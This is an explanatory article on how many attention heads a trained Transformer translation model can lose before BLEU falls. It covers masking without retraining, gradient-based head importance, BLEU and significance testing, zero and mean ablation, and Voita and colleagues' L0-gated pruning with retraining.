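# How many attention heads a trained Transformer translation model can lose before BLEU degrades

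## What is an attention head, and what does it mean to remove one?

The Transformer is a neural network architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Its central operation is attention, in which each word of a sentence collects information from other words, giving some more weight than others. Every layer performs many of these operations in parallel, and each one is an attention head with its own parameters.

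Since 2019, researchers have removed heads from trained translation models to find out how many are necessary. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) could remove about a fifth of the heads before quality fell noticeably. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed more than four fifths of the heads from one of their models with almost no loss in BLEU, the usual automatic score for translations. The two teams used different models and removed the heads in different ways, so their figures can't be compared directly.

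### The path of a sentence

A translation Transformer has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Both the encoder and the decoder represent each token as a vector and pass these vectors through a series of layers. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, each vector is a list of 512 numbers, and the encoder and decoder have six layers each. An encoder layer consists of an attention sub-layer and a small feed-forward network that processes each token's vector separately. A decoder layer has two attention sub-layers before its feed-forward network.

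Suppose the model is translating "The cat sleeps" into French as "Le chat dort", with each word as one token. In encoder self-attention, each source token draws on the other source tokens, so the vector for "sleeps" can take in information about its subject, "cat". Once the decoder has produced "Le chat", the current position draws on those two words through decoder self-attention, which helps with grammar and word order. The model blocks it from drawing on later words. In decoder-encoder attention, also called cross-attention or context attention, the same position draws on the encoder's vectors for the three English words, where a large weight on "sleeps" would be useful. The source sentence reaches the decoder only through this kind of attention. After the last layer, the decoder converts the current position's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "dort" should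 have the highest.

### One head, and several

Heads in all three places do the same calculation:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Each token that collects information has a query vector, a row of $Q$, and each token that supplies information has a key and a value, which are rows of $K$ and $V$. The head takes the dot product of a query with every key to get one score per supplying token, then divides the scores by the square root of the key length $d_k$. Without this division, long vectors would produce very large scores and slow down training. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. The queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence in self-attention, while in decoder-encoder attention the queries come from the decoder and the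 keys and values come from the encoder.

A single head can form only one weighted average per token. Multi-head attention forms several at once, so that one head can look at the neighbouring word while another looks at the verb:

$$\mathrm{MultiHead}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{Concat}(\mathrm{head}_1,\dots,\mathrm{head}_h)\,W^O$$

$$\mathrm{head}_i=\mathrm{Attention}(QW_i^Q,\;KW_i^K,\;VW_i^V)$$

The base model has $h=8$ heads per attention sub-layer. In each head, the matrices $W_i^Q$, $W_i^K$ and $W_i^V$ each project a token's 512-dimensional vector to 64 dimensions. The sub-layer concatenates the eight 64-dimensional head outputs into a 512-dimensional vector, and the output matrix $W^O$ mixes them.

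In this form the heads look hard to separate, since one matrix acts on all of them. But the output of head $i$ only ever meets its own 64 rows of $W^O$. If $W_i^O$ stands for that block of rows, the same result is a plain sum, which is how Michel and colleagues write it:

$$\mathrm{MultiHead}(Q,K,V)=\sum_{i=1}^{h}\mathrm{head}_i\,W_i^O$$

The Transformer also has a residual connection around every sub-layer, which adds the sub-layer's input $x$ to its output. Layer normalisation then brings the resulting vector to a standard scale. With a switch $\xi_i$ for each head, equal to 1 if the head is in place and 0 if it is gone, the sub-layer as a whole computes

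$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}\left(x+\sum_{i=1}^{h}\xi_i\,\mathrm{head}_i\,W_i^O\right)$$

Removing a head deletes one term from the sum. The other heads still contribute their terms, and $x$ passes through unchanged. If a sub-layer loses all its heads, the residual connection remains as the only link to the previous layer, as Voita and colleagues point out. The model still produces output, but its later layers receive vectors unlike those they received in training. The damage depends on how much those layers relied on the missing term.

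### How many heads there are

The base model has 6 encoder layers and 6 decoder layers, with 8 heads in each attention sub-layer. That makes 48 heads of encoder self-attention, 48 of decoder self-attention and 48 of decoder-encoder attention, or 144 in all. The large model, usually called "Transformer-big", has the same number of layers but 16 heads per sub-layer, which makes 96 of each kind and 288 in all. Michel and colleagues pruned a model of this size. Not every Transformer-big has 288 heads, though. In *Losing Heads in the Lottery* (2020), Behnke and Heafield started from one with only 8 heads per sub-layer, or 144 in all.

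Sparsity, the share of heads removed, depends on which heads are counted. Voita and colleagues removed 38 of 48 encoder heads from one model, which is 79% of its encoder self-attention heads but 26% of all its heads. Sparsity also differs from the share of weights removed. A head in the base model has four 512-by-64 matrices, or about 131,000 of the model's 65 million weights. Michel and colleagues estimate that all the attention heads together make up roughly a third of their model's weights. Most of the rest are in the feed-forward networks and vocabulary tables, which head pruning does not remove.

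### Masking, removal, and other kinds of pruning

The simplest way to remove a head is to mask it, which means setting $\xi_i$ to zero and leaving the head's weights in the model. Michel and colleagues did this in their BLEU experiments. Voita and colleagues put a gate in the same position, a number between 0 and 1 that the model can learn. Masking is enough to measure the loss in quality because the model produces the same translations as it would without the head. However, masking saves no memory, and it saves no time if the computer still computes the head's output before multiplying it by zero.

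Physical removal deletes the head's four matrices and leaves a layer with fewer heads. Behnke and Heafield did this to speed up translation. After they removed 72% of the heads from their Turkish–English model, it translated a test set on one graphics processor in 31.55 seconds instead of 46.75, although it had only about 5% fewer weights. The speedup can vary with batch size. When Michel and colleagues physically removed half the heads of BERT, a Transformer that analyses text and has no decoder, it ran 17.5% faster on large batches of sentences but only about 2% faster on one sentence at a time. Version 5 of Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library removed the ready-made code for head masking and pruning from the attention layers of most models, according to *Inside the Transformers v5 Release from HuggingFace*.

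Two other kinds of pruning produce sparsity figures that readers can easily mistake for the share of heads removed. One deletes individual weights scattered through the matrices. Behnke and Heafield cite Brix, Bahar and Ney (2020), who removed 80% of a translation model's weights this way, which lowered BLEU by 2 points and did not make the model faster. Processors can compute faster with a smaller matrix, but seldom with a full-sized one that has scattered zeros.

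The other deletes links between token positions. Rugina, Dangovski and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Informed Global Sparseness in Attention Mechanisms for Deep Neural Networks*, averaged each head's attention weights over the training data, blocked the weakest links and retrained the model. On English–German, blocking 80% of the links in encoder self-attention lowered BLEU from 26.73 to 26.11. The model kept all its heads and weights, so the result shows that each head can work with fewer connections but doesn't show how many heads the model needs.

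### BLEU

BLEU measures how far the word sequences in a translation match those in a human reference translation. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed it in 2002 as a cheap substitute for human judges. In its usual form, with sequences of one to four words, it is

$$\mathrm{BLEU}=100\cdot\mathrm{BP}\cdot\exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\right),\qquad \mathrm{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}$$

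Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference, $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ is the length of the reference. BLEU originally ran from 0 to 1, and the factor of 100 converts it to the "points" researchers now report. A word in the output counts as a match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. In an example from Papineni and colleagues, the output is "the" repeated seven times and the reference contains "the" twice, so the one-word precision is 2/7. The brevity penalty, BP, stops a system from scoring well by translating only the easy parts.

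If the reference is "the cat sleeps on the mat" and the output is "the cat sleeps on a mat", five of the six single words match, as do three of the five pairs, two of the four triples and one of the three runs of four. The lengths are equal, so there is no length penalty, and the score is the fourth root of 5/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3, or 53.7. If the output stops after "the cat sleeps on", all four precisions rise to 1 and the penalty is $e^{1-6/4}=0.61$, so the truncated sentence scores 60.7, higher than the complete sentence with one wrong article. BLEU is too erratic for single sentences, so it pools the counts and lengths over a whole test set, often about three thousand sentences. Even then, it compares wording, not meaning, and misses some kinds of damage.

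The score also depends on tokenisation, here meaning the rules for splitting text into words and punctuation before counting. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored the same output from a German–English system under several common settings and got results up to 1.8 points apart. Tokenised BLEU uses whatever splitting the researchers applied, while standardised BLEU, as computed by Post's program SacreBLEU, applies one fixed scheme to plain text. *TensorBLEU* (2025) still describes SacreBLEU as the standard for published results.

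BLEU scores depend on how the text is tokenised, which matters when comparing head-pruning results. In *Scaling Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Edunov and colleagues (2018) reported 43.2 tokenised BLEU for their English–French model but 41.4 with SacreBLEU on the same test set. Michel and colleagues took their model from that work and reported only tokenised scores, as Behnke and Heafield note when they compare results. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021) found that nearly 40% of translation papers from 2019 and 2020 compared their scores with ones copied from other papers. For pruning, it is safer to compare how far each model fell from its own unpruned score, although tokenisation can shift that difference a little too.

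### When a drop counts as degradation

A small drop in BLEU may come from the choice of test sentences. The textbook formula for a margin of error does not apply, because BLEU is not an average of sentence scores. Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, proposed paired bootstrap resampling instead. The two systems being compared each translate the test set once. A program then builds a new test set of the same size by drawing sentences from the original at random, with repeats allowed, and computes both systems' BLEU on it. It does this perhaps 1,000 times. If one system scores higher on at least 95% of these sets, the difference is significant at the 95% level.

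The test can miss real differences. Koehn compared two systems whose scores differed by 0.5 BLEU points on 30,000 sentences, and on test sets of 3,000 sentences the method detected the gap only 30% of the time. He adds that such figures depend heavily on how similar the systems are. Removing one head leaves a model very similar to the original, so the test can detect much smaller changes. Michel and colleagues found a 0.15-point rise significant at the stricter 99% level. However, they tested 96 encoder heads one by one, and at that level about one head in a hundred would appear significant by chance. *Statistical significance testing* (2020), a blog post on translation research, calls it "laughably easy" to obtain significance with this method. The resampling also accounts only for the choice of test sentences, not for randomness in training, which alone may shift the score of a further-trained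 model by a few tenths of a point.

"Degrades" can therefore mean a statistically detectable drop, which may be too small for any reader to notice, or a drop of a few tenths of a point, whether or not anyone has tested its significance. BLEU fell by 0.15 points when Voita and colleagues removed 38 encoder heads, and by 0.25 when they removed 44 of 48 on a corpus of film subtitles. They count drops this small as keeping the model's quality, and Behnke and Heafield are about as tolerant. Collapse is a loss of many points, which needs no significance test. Michel and colleagues caused a collapse by leaving a single head in the last layer of decoder-encoder attention. Even with the best choice of head, BLEU fell from 36.05 to 22.49.

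## How much BLEU is lost when heads are switched off without retraining?

The most direct way to find out how many heads a translation model needs is to mask some of them, leave all the other weights unchanged, and translate a test set again. Michel and colleagues did this with the large English–French model that Ott and colleagues released in 2018. With all 288 heads, the model scored 36.05 tokenised BLEU on newstest2013, a test set of news articles. BLEU fell quickly once more than about a fifth of the heads were masked, and it was down by roughly 10 points when 60% were masked.

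### One head at a time

Michel and colleagues first masked one head at a time and measured the model's BLEU score. Masking most heads barely changed it. They report individual results for the 96 encoder self-attention heads, and 88 of these changed BLEU by no more than 0.15 points in either direction. Only eight heads made a significant difference at the 99% level, and masking four of those raised BLEU. The largest loss was 0.53 points, from a head in the first layer, and the largest gain was 0.24, from a head in the third.

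Eight significant effects are far more than chance alone would produce, so most of them are probably real. Significance depends on more than the size of the change in BLEU. Masking one head in the second layer gave a significant gain of 0.15 points, while masking either of two heads in the sixth layer gave the same gain but it was not significant. A small gain can be significant if masking the head changes few sentences and mostly improves them, but not if it changes many sentences, making some better and others worse.

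Masking a single encoder head usually raises BLEU slightly. Of the 96 changes, 71 are positive, 22 are negative and three round to zero. Gains are possible because training minimises the model's errors on the training data, not its BLEU on newstest2013, so a head that helps on average can do slight harm on a particular test set. Some of the gains may also be an artefact, because all 96 comparisons use the same unpruned score. If the full model happened to score a little low on this test set, every masked version looks a little better than it should.

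Michel and colleagues conclude that most heads are "redundant given the rest of the model". The qualification is important because each test masked only one head and left the other 287 in place. When they masked four fifths of the encoder heads together, BLEU fell to around 30, even though the single-head effects for all 96 encoder heads add up to a gain of about 2.6 points.

### Ranking the heads by importance

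There are about $4\times10^{61}$ ways to remove 58 of the 288 heads, too many to test. Michel and colleagues instead gave each head an importance score and removed the lowest-scoring heads first.

The score is an estimate of how much the model's loss would change if the head were gone. The loss $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the number that training minimises, and it is low when the model gives a high probability to the reference translation of sentence $x$. One could measure the change exactly by masking every head in turn, but that takes 288 runs over the data plus one for the full model. Michel and colleagues therefore treat the mask $\xi_h$ of head $h$ as a dial that can take any value between 1 and 0. The derivative of the loss at $\xi_h=1$ is the slope at the point where the head is fully on, and following that slope in a straight line down to zero gives

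$$\mathcal{L}(x;\xi_h=0)\;\approx\;\mathcal{L}(x;\xi_h=1)-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}$$

The size of the change is then roughly the size of the derivative. Averaged over the $N$ sentences $x_1,\dots,x_N$ of a data set, this is the importance score:

$$I_h=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x_n)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x_n)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x_n)}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x_n)}\right|$$

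The second form follows from the chain rule, because the mask multiplies $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$, the vector that the head adds to its layer's output. A head scores high if it adds a large vector and the loss is sensitive to changes along that vector. Backpropagation, the usual training procedure, computes these derivatives for all heads in one pass, so scoring the heads takes no more computation than training on the same sentences. Michel and colleagues used the news test sets from 2009 to 2012 to score the heads and kept newstest2013 for measuring BLEU.

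Without the absolute value, opposite effects would cancel. If masking a head would raise the loss by 2 on one sentence and lower it by 2 on another, the plain average would be zero, the same as for a head that does nothing, but the average of the absolute values would be 2.

This cancellation is normal in a trained model. The score comes from *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov et al., 2016), which reports that the average derivative tends to zero as image-recognition networks are trained. In an attention head, turning down $\xi_h$ has the same effect as shrinking the head's output matrix $W_h^O$, and training has already adjusted that matrix until small changes no longer lower the average loss. The signed average is therefore close to zero for useful and useless heads alike. The derivative can still be large on individual sentences. If its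 values follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, their average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$. So $I_h$ reflects how strongly the loss on single sentences depends on the head, whether the head raises or lowers that loss.

Raw scores tend to be larger in some layers than in others, so they must also be rescaled before heads from different layers can be ranked together. Following Molchanov and colleagues, Michel and colleagues divide each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer. In one image network, this raised the rank correlation between the estimated and measured importance of the network's parts from 0.14 to 0.73. However, it also gives every layer scores of the same overall size, so a layer that contributes little as a whole can still keep several heads.

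The straight line is also only an approximation. Where the loss curves between "on" and "off", the slope at "on" can give a misleading estimate of the change in loss. Molchanov and colleagues left out the correction for curvature mainly because it takes so much computation.

### Removing many heads at once

After ranking the heads, Michel and colleagues masked the lowest-scoring 10%, about 29 of the 288, and measured BLEU. They then masked the next 10%, and so on, without retraining. They report no noticeable drop in BLEU up to 20%, or about 58 heads, and a sharp drop after that. "Noticeable" is a judgement from the curve, since they give no significance test. Using the same procedure, they removed 40% of the heads of BERT, a text-analysis model, before its accuracy fell.

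Michel and colleagues published their results as curves, without a table of scores. Behnke and Heafield put the loss from pruning after training at about 3 BLEU points with 40% of the heads removed and 10 points with 60% removed. If those figures refer to the large English–French model, as they seem to, its score fell from 36 to about 33 and then to about 26. On that reading, removing the first 58 heads barely lowered the score, removing the next 58 lowered it by about 3 points, and removing 58 more lowered it by another 7. Much of the loss comes from pruning decoder-encoder attention, which reduces BLEU far more than pruning self-attention does.

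Michel and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller German–English model with 8 heads per sub-layer, or 144 in all, trained on data from IWSLT 2014, a workshop on spoken-language translation. Masking 40% of its heads, about 58, left 85–90% of the original BLEU score. For a model that scores 30, this would be a loss of 3 to 4.5 points, similar to the large model's loss with the same share of heads masked. Michel and colleagues pruned the smaller model as it stood after each epoch (a pass through the training data), and the 85–90% figure holds from the tenth epoch to the end. As with the large model, they did not retrain it after pruning, although Behnke and Heafield cite the figure as a result of pruning during training.

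BLEU can fall faster in other models. In *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021) applied the method to their own German–English model, which had only 72 heads. Removing 12 of them reduced BLEU to 11.18.

The order of removal also matters. Michel and colleagues also tried ranking the heads by how much BLEU changed when each was masked alone. BLEU fell faster with this order than with the gradient score, even though this order had an unfair advantage because the measurements behind it came from newstest2013 itself. In the paper's published NeurIPS 2019 reviews, one reviewer asked how this could be.

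Noise is probably part of the answer. Most single-head effects are a few hundredths of a point, too small to rank the heads reliably. Another explanation is that a ranking by measured BLEU first removes the heads whose absence raised the score, and removing some of these changes the model's output a lot, even though the changes are favourable on balance. In image networks, Molchanov and colleagues kept more accuracy by removing the parts with the smallest effect in either direction than by removing those whose absence helped most, even with exact measurements of the loss. They suggest that each large change makes the network less stable, even when it lowers the loss, and that the instability accumulates. The gradient score measures the size of the effect but not its direction, so ranking by it leaves such heads in place for longer.

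### Why single removals understate joint ones

Testing heads individually can give misleading results when two heads do the same job. Suppose heads A and B both detect that the subject of a sentence is plural, and each adds 1 to the same entry of the verb's vector. Later layers produce the plural verb form whenever that entry is at least 0.8. Suppose also the model scores 36 BLEU when it gets these verbs right and 33 when it gets them wrong.

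| Heads in place | Plural signal | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 36 |
| A only | 1 | 36 |
| B only | 1 | 36 |
| Neither | 0 | 33 |

Masking head A alone doesn't lower BLEU, and neither does masking head B alone. Masking both lowers it by 3 points, even though the individual losses add up to zero, because each head is redundant only while the other is active.

The gradient score has the same weakness. With both heads on, the signal is 2, and turning either head down slightly leaves it far above the threshold of 0.8. The slope is therefore zero for both A and B, so they rank last and the same 10% step may remove both. Recomputing the scores after removing A would not help in this example, because the signal from B is 1, still above the threshold, and B's slope is still zero. Only switching B off completely would show that the model now depends on it. Real networks respond more smoothly,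 so B's score would usually rise somewhat once A was gone.

Single removals can also overstate the joint loss. If later layers need the combined signal from two heads and can't use either alone, masking one head might lower BLEU by 3 points, and masking both would still lower it by 3, not 6. In the English–French model, single removals seem mostly to understate the joint loss, at least in the encoder, where the individual effects add up to a gain but removing the heads together causes a loss. Duplicate heads may not be the only reason, since later layers that can compensate for the small disturbance from one masked head may not be able to do so for a hundred.

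Language models show a related effect, in which later parts of the model make up for a missing head. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one layer of attention heads was disabled, a later layer appeared to take over its function. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for this "self-repair" one head at a time. They measured how much each head directly adds to the model's score for the correct next word, then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured how far the score fell. If a head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed this gap, though the repair was rarely complete and varied greatly from word to word.

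Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose that models compensate for a lost component because later components push back against it less, a simpler mechanism than spare heads switching on. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and gradually weakened the one or two neurons that carried most of the answer. Of the 81 later components they examined, 52 were counterweights, which push against those neurons even in the intact model. As the neurons' signal weakened, the counterweights pushed back less, in proportion to the signal removed. For example, if a component adds 3 to the right answer and a counterweight takes away 1 in response, removing the component lowers the total by 2 instead of 3.

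Under either account, the loss from removing one head is smaller than the head's own contribution. The models in these studies have no separate encoder and are not specialised for translation, so their results support the explanation for the English–French model only by analogy.

### Zero or the average output?

A masked head adds a vector of zeros, which is not the same as adding no information. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over many inputs and the deviation from that average on the current one:

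$$\mathrm{Att}_h(x)=\mu_h+\delta_h(x)$$

A head's output is the sum of its mean $\mu_h$ and a deviation $\delta_h(x)$, and only the deviation depends on the sentence. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces the output with $\mu_h$, which removes only the deviation.

Suppose a head adds 9, 10 or 11 to some entry of a vector, depending on the sentence. In training, the later layers received only values near 10 from it. Mean ablation always gives them 10, which is off by at most 1. Zero ablation gives them 0, which is off by about 10 and outside the range they were trained on. In the extreme case, a head always adds the same constant and so carries no information, yet zero ablation can make it look vital, as *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) points out.

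Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two kinds of damage deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information about the input that the head would have contributed. Spoofing is the disruption that the replacement value causes, either because it resembles the head's output for a different input or because it fits no input. To minimize spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones. No other constant, including zero and the mean, can do less damage by this measure.

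The comparison used GPT-2 small, an early language model, which had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zeros, and 33.0% as much as replacing it with the mean. So nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeros was spoofing, and using the mean removed much of it but not all.

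Whether a head's output is replaced with zeros or with its mean matters less when the model needs the information the head carries, because losing that information causes most of the damage. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test on Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger language model, in which the five heads most important for school mathematics problems were disabled. Performance on these problems fell by 40.6 percentage points with zeros and 36.3 with means, a difference well within the variation between runs.

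Replacing a head's output with zeros can also make the BLEU loss look too small. Layer normalisation rescales the whole vector after the heads have added their outputs, so removing one output gives everything else in the vector more weight. Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation sometimes raised the correct word's score for this reason alone, even though the removed head had been increasing it. The same effect might explain some of the small BLEU gains in the English–French model, but nobody has shown this.

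Michel and colleagues replaced the outputs of removed heads only with zeros, so their curve does not separate the two kinds of damage. Some of the 3 BLEU points lost with 40% of heads removed, and of the 10 lost with 60% removed, may come from missing constants that the later layers had adapted to. Each constant is a removed head's average output, a fixed vector of 1,024 numbers in Transformer-big. The vectors for all the removed heads in a sub-layer can be summed into one, so the model could keep that sum and drop the heads' weight matrices, without retraining and with almost no extra memory or time.

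## How much BLEU is lost when the model is retrained as its heads are pruned?

A translation model loses far less BLEU if its other weights keep training while heads are pruned. Voita and colleagues pruned heads this way in 2019, and one of their English–Russian models lost only 0.24 BLEU points with 60% of its heads removed. Michel and colleagues' English–French model lost about 10 points when the same share was removed without retraining. The two studies also used different models and different ways of choosing heads, so retraining may not explain the whole gap.

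Voita and colleagues pruned two base Transformers, each with 144 heads. One had been trained on 2.5 million sentence pairs from WMT, an annual translation competition that supplies training data, and the other on 6 million subtitle pairs from the OpenSubtitles2018 corpus. Subtitle files in two languages often don't line up, so the team kept only pairs whose times on screen overlapped by at least 90%.

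### A gate on every head

Each head has a gate $g_i$, a number between 0 and 1, which replaces Michel and colleagues' mask $\xi_i$. Training opens or closes each gate, and the gates do not depend on the input sentence.

Ordinary training does little to push gates to zero, because even a nearly useless head does no harm. Voita and colleagues therefore wanted to penalize the number of gates that are not exactly zero, called the $L_0$ norm. But training relies on gradients, and this number has no useful gradient. It stays the same when a gate moves from 0.8 to 0.7 or from 0.1 to 0.01, then drops by one when the gate reaches zero.

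Voita and colleagues wanted to switch heads off completely. Penalizing the sum of the gate values would provide a gradient, but it would also weaken useful heads. And training could lower the penalty without changing a head's contribution, by halving its gate and doubling its output matrix $W_i^O$.

### Random gates

Their solution comes from *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017), which used it to prune other kinds of neural network. Each gate becomes a random variable that the model redraws for every training batch, and training adjusts the gate's odds of being open. The expected number of open gates changes smoothly with these odds, so it has a slope.

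Louizos and colleagues created the Hard Concrete distribution by stretching the Concrete distribution, a smooth substitute for a coin flip, slightly beyond 0 and 1, then setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. This lets a gate reach exactly 0 and close its head, which the original Concrete distribution never does. A plain coin flip for each gate could also close heads, and the penalty would have a slope, but the translation loss would depend on gates that jump between 0 and 1. The usual ways of estimating a slope through such jumps are noisy or biased.

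To draw a gate value, the program picks a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\log u-\log(1-u)+\log\alpha}{\beta}\right),\qquad \bar{s}=s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma,\qquad g=\min(1,\max(0,\bar{s}))$$

The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the values of $s$ cluster near 0 and 1. The second step stretches the range to run from $\gamma$, a little below 0, to $\zeta$, a little above 1. The third step sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. In a blog post on the method, Voita explains that training adjusts $\log\alpha$. Each head has its own $\log\alpha$, and a higher value makes the head's gate more likely to be open.

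The probability that a gate is open, even partly, has a simple formula:

$$P(g_i\neq 0)=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\log\alpha_i-\beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

Adding up these probabilities over all gated heads gives the expected number of open gates, $L_C$, which takes the place of the count. Training then minimises

$$L=L_{\mathrm{xent}}+\lambda L_C$$

where $L_{\mathrm{xent}}$ is the ordinary translation loss and the coefficient $\lambda$ is the price of keeping one head open.

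### One gate in numbers

A published implementation by the programmer justheuristic has default settings of $\beta=0.33$, $\gamma=-0.1$ and $\zeta=1.1$. Suppose a head has $\log\alpha=0$, so that its gate favours neither side. Three draws might go as follows:

| Random number $u$ | $s$ | Stretched value $\bar{s}$ | Gate $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.774 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
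| 0.8 | 0.985 | 1.08 | 1 |

The head contributes nothing in the first batch, 83% of its usual output in the second, and all of it in the third. Over many batches, the gate is shut 31% of the time, fully open 31% of the time, and partly open the other 38%. The probability that it is at least partly open is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(0.791)=0.69$, so it adds 0.69 to $L_C$.

If training lowers $\log\alpha$ from 0 to −1, the probability that the gate is open falls from 0.69 to 0.45. With $\lambda=0.01$, this reduces the penalty by 0.0024, so the total loss falls if the head's more frequent absence raises the translation loss by less than that. If further decreases also lower the total loss, $\log\alpha$ keeps falling, and at −3 the gate is shut in 90% of batches and fully open in only 2%. For a useful head, the translation loss pushes $\log\alpha$ up instead, and at 3 the gate is fully open in 90% of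 batches and shut in 2%.

Permanently closing a gate removes its full 0.01 penalty, so closing it is worthwhile if the translation loss rises by less than 0.01 after the rest of the model adapts. A head that looks important in the original model can still be pruned if the other weights can learn to compensate for its removal.

### Why the gates end up open or shut

The penalty is the same for a gate fixed at 0.3 as for one fixed at 1, so it doesn't favour fully open gates. Yet Voita and colleagues found that nearly every gate ended up either almost always shut or almost always fully open. They attribute this to the randomness. A gate near $\log\alpha=0$ gives the later layers the head's full output in one batch and nothing in the next, and no single set of weights suits both cases. Moving $\log\alpha$ far from 0 in either direction makes the head's output predictable, which lowers the translation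 loss.

The cut-off at 0 and 1 probably helps hold the gates there. When a draw lands beyond 0 or 1, a tiny change in $\log\alpha$ doesn't change the gate, so the translation loss gives that gate no gradient in that batch. In the example, 38% of draws fall between 0 and 1 when $\log\alpha$ is 0, but only 8% do when it is −3 or 3, so a gate that has drifted far to one side seldom gets a gradient from the translation loss that could move it back.

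After training, Voita and colleagues replace each random gate with a fixed value of 0 or 1, whichever is more likely. This leaves an ordinary Transformer with fewer heads, so no partly open gates affect its BLEU score.

Pruning began only after the full model had finished its normal training. In preliminary tests, this gave BLEU scores 0.2 to 0.6 points higher than applying the pruning penalty from random initial weights.

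### Setting the number of heads

The method has no setting for the number of heads to keep. Voita and colleagues pruned the model several times with different values of $\lambda$, and the number of heads left depended on the value. They give 0.1 as an example on their code page and warn that other data sets may need other values.

The number of heads kept can be hard to control through $\lambda$. Li and colleagues found that raising $\lambda$ from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number from 30 to 11, and that a higher $\lambda$ sometimes left more heads. No matter how small they made $\lambda$, the model never kept more than 117 heads. The model must have been BERT, which has 144 heads, since their translation model had only 72. Behnke and Heafield had better control when they ran the original code on an English–German model, where $\lambda$ values of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 removed 22%, 53% and 67%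 of the heads.

### Pruning only the encoder

Voita and colleagues first put gates on only the 48 encoder self-attention heads. They froze the decoder and continued training only the encoder's weights and the gates, because a trainable decoder could have compensated for the missing heads. For example, suppose an encoder head adds information about the subject "cat" to the vector for "sleeps". If that head is removed, a trainable decoder could learn to attend to "cat" directly when it produces the verb. BLEU would then stay high, but it would no longer show how few heads the encoder needs when the decoder doesn't compensate.

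Freezing the decoder also makes the test harder in one respect, because the pruned encoder has to produce vectors that the unchanged decoder can still use. The encoder's surviving heads and feed-forward networks can still change to compensate for the pruned heads, and some surviving heads did take on additional functions.

On WMT, 10 of the 48 encoder heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU points of the full model. On subtitles, keeping only four heads lowered BLEU by 0.25 points. That encoder had six layers, so at least two of them had no self-attention and processed each token separately.

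The loss in the WMT result is much smaller than the loss from pruning without retraining. When Michel and colleagues masked about the same share of encoder heads, four fifths, without retraining, their model's score fell by about 6 points. Retraining also kept the loss small in an encoder with 12 layers instead of six. *Efficient Inference For Neural Machine Translation* (Hsu, Garg and colleagues, 2020) used the same gates on an English–German model with 12 encoder layers and one decoder layer. Cutting its encoder heads from 96 to 22 lowered BLEU from 29.2 to 29.0.

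### Pruning all three kinds of attention

Voita and colleagues then put gates on all 144 heads, which are split among encoder self-attention, decoder self-attention and decoder-encoder attention. The totals below combine the three kinds, although the gates removed encoder heads most readily.

| Training data | Heads kept, of 144 | Share removed | BLEU | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 144 | 0% | 29.6 | |
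| WMT | 75 | 48% | 29.62 | +0.02 |
| WMT | 58 | 60% | 29.36 | −0.24 |
| WMT | 36 | 75% | 29.06 | −0.54 |
| WMT | 26 | 82% | 28.90 | −0.70 |
| Subtitles | 144 | 0% | 32.4 | |
| Subtitles | 104 | 28% | 32.24 | −0.16 |
| Subtitles | 61 | 58% | 32.23 | −0.17 |
| Subtitles | 28 | 81% | 32.27 | −0.13 |

On WMT, the model could lose nearly half its heads without losing BLEU. After that, BLEU declined steadily, by about 0.15 points for every ten heads removed, without the sudden drop that Michel and colleagues found after pruning 20% of heads. BLEU must drop sharply at some point, since a model without any decoder-encoder attention has no access to the source sentence, but the experiment stopped before that point, with 26 heads left.

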